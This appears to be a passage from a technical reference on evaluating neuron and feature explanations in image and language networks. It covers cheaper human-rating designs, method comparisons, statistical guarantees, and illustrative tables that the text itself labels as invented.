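|(activation − average activation) × (SigLIP estimate − average estimate)|

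One-fifth of the selection probability is spread evenly over all images, so every image can be chosen even if SigLIP makes a mistake about it. To keep the result unbiased, an image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts for one-twentieth as much. This method needs about a thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling.

The second problem is that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Even a majority vote of three such raters is wrong 13% of the time, which for a rare concept produces far more false labels than true ones. The study instead calculates the probability that the concept is present:

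odds after rating = odds before rating × (0.77 ÷ 0.23)^(yes votes − no votes)

If the concept has a 5% chance of being in an image before any votes, two yes votes out of three raise that to only 15%, and three yes votes raise it to 66%. A majority vote would count both cases as a definite yes. The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. If SigLIP gives a starting probability of 90%, two yes votes out of three raise it to 97%.

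This method needs about a third as many ratings. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40, from $90,000 to $2,160 for the whole study. That paid for 1,000 explanations, from five methods applied to 100 random neurons in each of two ImageNet networks. Three raters judged 180 images per explanation. These are the average correlations for one-concept explanations:

| Method | ResNet-50, same start | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ViT-B/16, same start | ViT-B/16, SigLIP start |
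|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, limited to one concept | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Oikarinen and Weng's method comes first in every column, and the study suggests this is because it was designed to fit the whole range of activations. But this version also gets its labels from SigLIP, so a SigLIP starting point may favour it. Without that starting point, its lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance in both networks (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The newer methods based on language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did not beat the simpler ones.

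The study has other weaknesses as a model for future work. Most methods found their explanations on the same ImageNet images that the raters later judged, although Oikarinen and colleagues advise using separate images for the two steps. With one concept and so many images, the overlap probably inflates scores only a little. Agreement between raters was also low, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the authors reached 0.77 on a separate test set. The estimated correlation for a single neuron was typically off by 20% to 25% of its value, which is acceptable for an average over 100 neurons but not for ranking individual ones.

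### Formulas on the same scale

The raters never saw a concept formula. An appendix does score longer explanations, with SigLIP in place of people. It turns formulas into predictions by treating concepts as independent: AND multiplies the two probabilities, NOT subtracts one from 1, and OR is

P(A OR B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

If SigLIP gives "dog" 0.6 and "car" 0.5, the prediction for "dog OR car" is 0.8. Most results cover every neuron in the layer, 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 3,072 in the transformer:

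| Method | ResNet-50, one concept | ResNet-50, longer | ViT-B/16, one concept | ViT-B/16, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, then three-concept formulas | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| INVERT, one concept, then three | 0.187 | 0.234 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| Weighted sum, human labels | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.324 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP labels | 0.241 | 0.377 | 0.297 | 0.349 |

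Mu and Andreas's formulas gain only 0.016 over Network Dissection on ResNet-50, much less than the weighted sums gain from extra concepts. Clustered Compositional Explanations, with up to 15 concepts per neuron, reached 0.151 on a subset of the same layer. In the transformer, INVERT's longer formulas predict activations worse than its single concepts, which fits the earlier finding that searching by AUC tends to pick formulas that are too narrow.

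The test put Mu and Andreas's formulas at a disadvantage. They had to predict activations on ImageNet photographs, but their concepts came from Broden, which lacks the animal species needed to describe many ImageNet neurons. For the transformer, methods that need an activation map also received one with the same value at every position. Scores might well be better on a scene network.

A human study of formulas is affordable. Rating each of three concepts on 180 images would cost about $6.50 per neuron, or $7,000 for 1,080 neurons. SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study, so researchers could score every neuron with SigLIP and have raters check a random subset.

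### What statistical guarantees add

The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) warns that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples, and calls for statistical methods to correct for screening thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also warns against relying on unstable single estimates, though some tools for these problems already exist.

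Yan and colleagues extend their error margins to searches by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. If 500 images activate the neuron or show the concept, the worst-case margin for IoU is 0.06 for a description chosen in advance, 0.10 for the best of 1,198 concepts and 0.16 for the best of 15 billion formulas. Reducing the last margin to 0.02 would take about 34,000 such images. Scoring the chosen formula on held-out images would take only about 4,600 such images for the same margin, because only one candidate remains.

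They also test whether an explanation survives a change of images. They resample the probing dataset 100 times, search again each time and count how often the most common concept wins:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection needed seven concepts on average to cover 90% of the runs. Reporting this list is more accurate than reporting a single label, but a label that is stable across runs can still describe a neuron poorly. For example, Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, where its average correlation in *Beyond Top Activations* was only 0.034, although the two studies prepared the activations differently.

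Yan and colleagues can also guarantee, with a certain probability, that the list contains the right concept, but only if that concept is among the candidates and clearly beats all the others. La Rosa and Gilpin found near-ties between concept formulas, so the second condition can fail for them.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to put an interval around the average effect of an intervention. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, the worst-case margin is the same as the one Yan and colleagues calculate for accuracy, so a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests. This holds only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. If they check after every 100 prompts and stop once the result looks good, they are more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's intervals stay valid however often researchers check. A version that adapts to the spread of the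 scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

One of Asiaee's experiments changes a prompt to disrupt GPT-2 Small's answer, then restores some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the original behaviour on average, and restoring just three recovered 96.4%. The method needed 102 tests to establish that the 13 heads recover at least 90%, and 110 tests to establish the same for the three. These tests don't show whether the other ten heads are worth including. Asiaee recommends checking this by running both sets on the same prompts and calculating an interval for the difference in recovery.

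The size of an effect also depends on the intervention. A simplified version of a small network for handwritten digits agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A table of effects therefore has to list exactly what the researchers changed and by how much.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tests 512 SAE features at once for a link to a label (whether a film review is positive). Each feature gets a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label. A classifier receives both the features and their decoys, and a feature passes if its weight exceeds its decoy's by a large enough margin. Enkhbayar set the margin so that at most 10% of the features that pass should be false discoveries, and 129 passed.

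Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also fail because another feature contains the same information. The 512 features were the most active of 32,768, so the 25% figure doesn't describe the whole SAE. The decoys also assume that activations roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when a feature is usually zero.

For neuron explanations, shuffled labels can take the place of decoys. If explanations for 600 neurons pass with the real labels and 60 pass when the researchers shuffle the labels and search again, roughly 10% of the 600 explanations are probably false.

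### Tables for image and text networks

All the numbers in the following tables are invented. The tables describe a study of 1,080 neurons from six image networks and 1,080 from six language models. The researchers use one part of the data to choose explanations, a second part to choose their length, and a third part to score them by correlation.

The first table gives the share of neurons that reach each score, with failures included. For image networks, the rows could be layers:

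| Image layer (invented) | Neurons drawn | No usable explanation | At least 0.1 | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 270 | 9 | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Lower middle | 270 | 11 | 44% | 10% | 2% |
| Upper middle | 270 | 8 | 58% | 17% | 4% |
| Late | 270 | 12 | 71% | 28% | 9% |
| All (95% interval) | 1,080 | 40 | 51% (46–56) | 15% (11–19) | 4% (2–6) |

For text, firing frequency is more informative, and the last row weights each band by its true size:

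| Tokens on which the neuron fires (invented) | Share of all neurons | Neurons drawn | At least 0.1 | At least 0.3 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 10% | 270 | 62% | 20% | 6% |
| 1–10% | 35% | 270 | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1–1% | 40% | 270 | 48% | 12% | 3% |
| Less than 0.1% | 15% | 270 | 30% | 6% | 1% |
| All, weighted | 100% | 1,080 | 49% | 14% | 4% |

The second table compares explanations of different sizes. Here the image version shows formula length and the text version shows set size, but both kinds of network need both:

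| Concepts in the image formula (invented) | Score on search images | Score on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

| Neurons in the text set (invented) | Best set, held-out F1 | Random sets that fire equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
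| Whole layer | 0.84 | – |

In the image example, the search score keeps rising with length, but everything after the third concept is useless on new photographs.

The third table repeats the held-out score under each control:

| Image explanation (invented) | Mean score | Neurons at 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with up to three concepts | 0.15 | 15% |
| Best single concept | 0.12 | 11% |
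| Formula from another neuron | 0.02 | 1% |
| New search with shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0% |
| New search in an untrained network | 0.04 | 2% |

| Text explanation (invented) | Mean score | Neurons at 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Description with up to three parts | 0.14 | 14% |
| Same description, second judging model | 0.10 | 9% |
| Best single part | 0.13 | 13% |
| Description from another neuron | 0.02 | 1% |
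| New search with shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0% |
| New search in a model with random weights | 0.10 | 9% |

The text version has an extra row because the labels come from a language model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scoring a feature through a written explanation measures both how interpretable the feature is and how good the explanation is. A second judge shows how much of the score depends on the first judge, though it doesn't separate these two factors.

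The fourth table reports what happens when researchers replace activations with their averages. The middle column covers the side effects that are easiest to miss, on inputs that activate some of the same neurons for other reasons:

| Image neurons replaced (invented) | Accuracy lost on described images | On related images | On all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 16 | 6.1 points | 1.9 | 0.3 |
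| Best single neuron | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Random set of 16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

| Text neurons replaced (invented) | Rise in loss on described text | On related text | On all other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 16 | 9.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Best single neuron | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Random set of 16 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The last table tests transfer. Researchers can score a formula unchanged on a second dataset, but a neuron has no obvious counterpart in a second network. There they have to draw new neurons and repeat the whole procedure with the same settings:

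| Image test (invented) | Best single concept | Formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, held-out photographs | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Second collection, same formulas | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| New network, new search | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

| Text test (invented) | Best single part | Full description | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, held-out articles | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fiction, same descriptions | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
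| New model, new search | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

### What would count for and against

The rules below are this reference's own proposal. The cut-offs are partly a matter of taste, but researchers should fix them before seeing the results. A result meets a cut-off only if its whole 95% interval lies on the stated side; otherwise it is inconclusive.

| Question | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
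| Do the explanations fit most neurons? | More than 50% of neurons reach 0.3 on held-out data | Fewer than 25% do |
| Do the extra concepts help? | Average held-out gain over the best single concept is above 0.02 | It is below 0.02 |
| Does the result depend on training? | The share at 0.3 is more than 5 points above the untrained network's | It is less than 5 points above |
| Is the set a better unit than one neuron? | For most features, F1 is more than 0.05 above the best neuron's and higher than for 95% of matched random sets | For most features, it fails either comparison |
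| Does the network use the set for this concept? | The effect on described inputs is more than twice that on related inputs and more than twice that of random sets | It is less than twice either |
| Does the gain carry over? | More than half of it remains on the second dataset | Less than half remains |

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in a neuron's activation, so the first rule is lenient. Still, 0.3 is about twice the 0.14 that Mu and Andreas's formulas averaged on ResNet-50. The 0.02 in the second rule is the gain Oikarinen and Weng require before adding a concept, although they apply it to one neuron at a time.

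Before applying the rules, researchers should run the whole procedure on neurons whose function they know, such as the output neurons of a classifier. If the explanations fail for those neurons too, the problem is in the labels or the search, and the study isn't evidence against compositional explanations.

In the invented image study, 15% of neurons reach 0.3 (interval 11% to 19%), which counts against the claim that formulas fit most neurons. If the interval for the gain of 0.03 is 0.022 to 0.038, the extra concepts help. For text, a gain of 0.01 (interval 0.003 to 0.017) would count against the longer descriptions.
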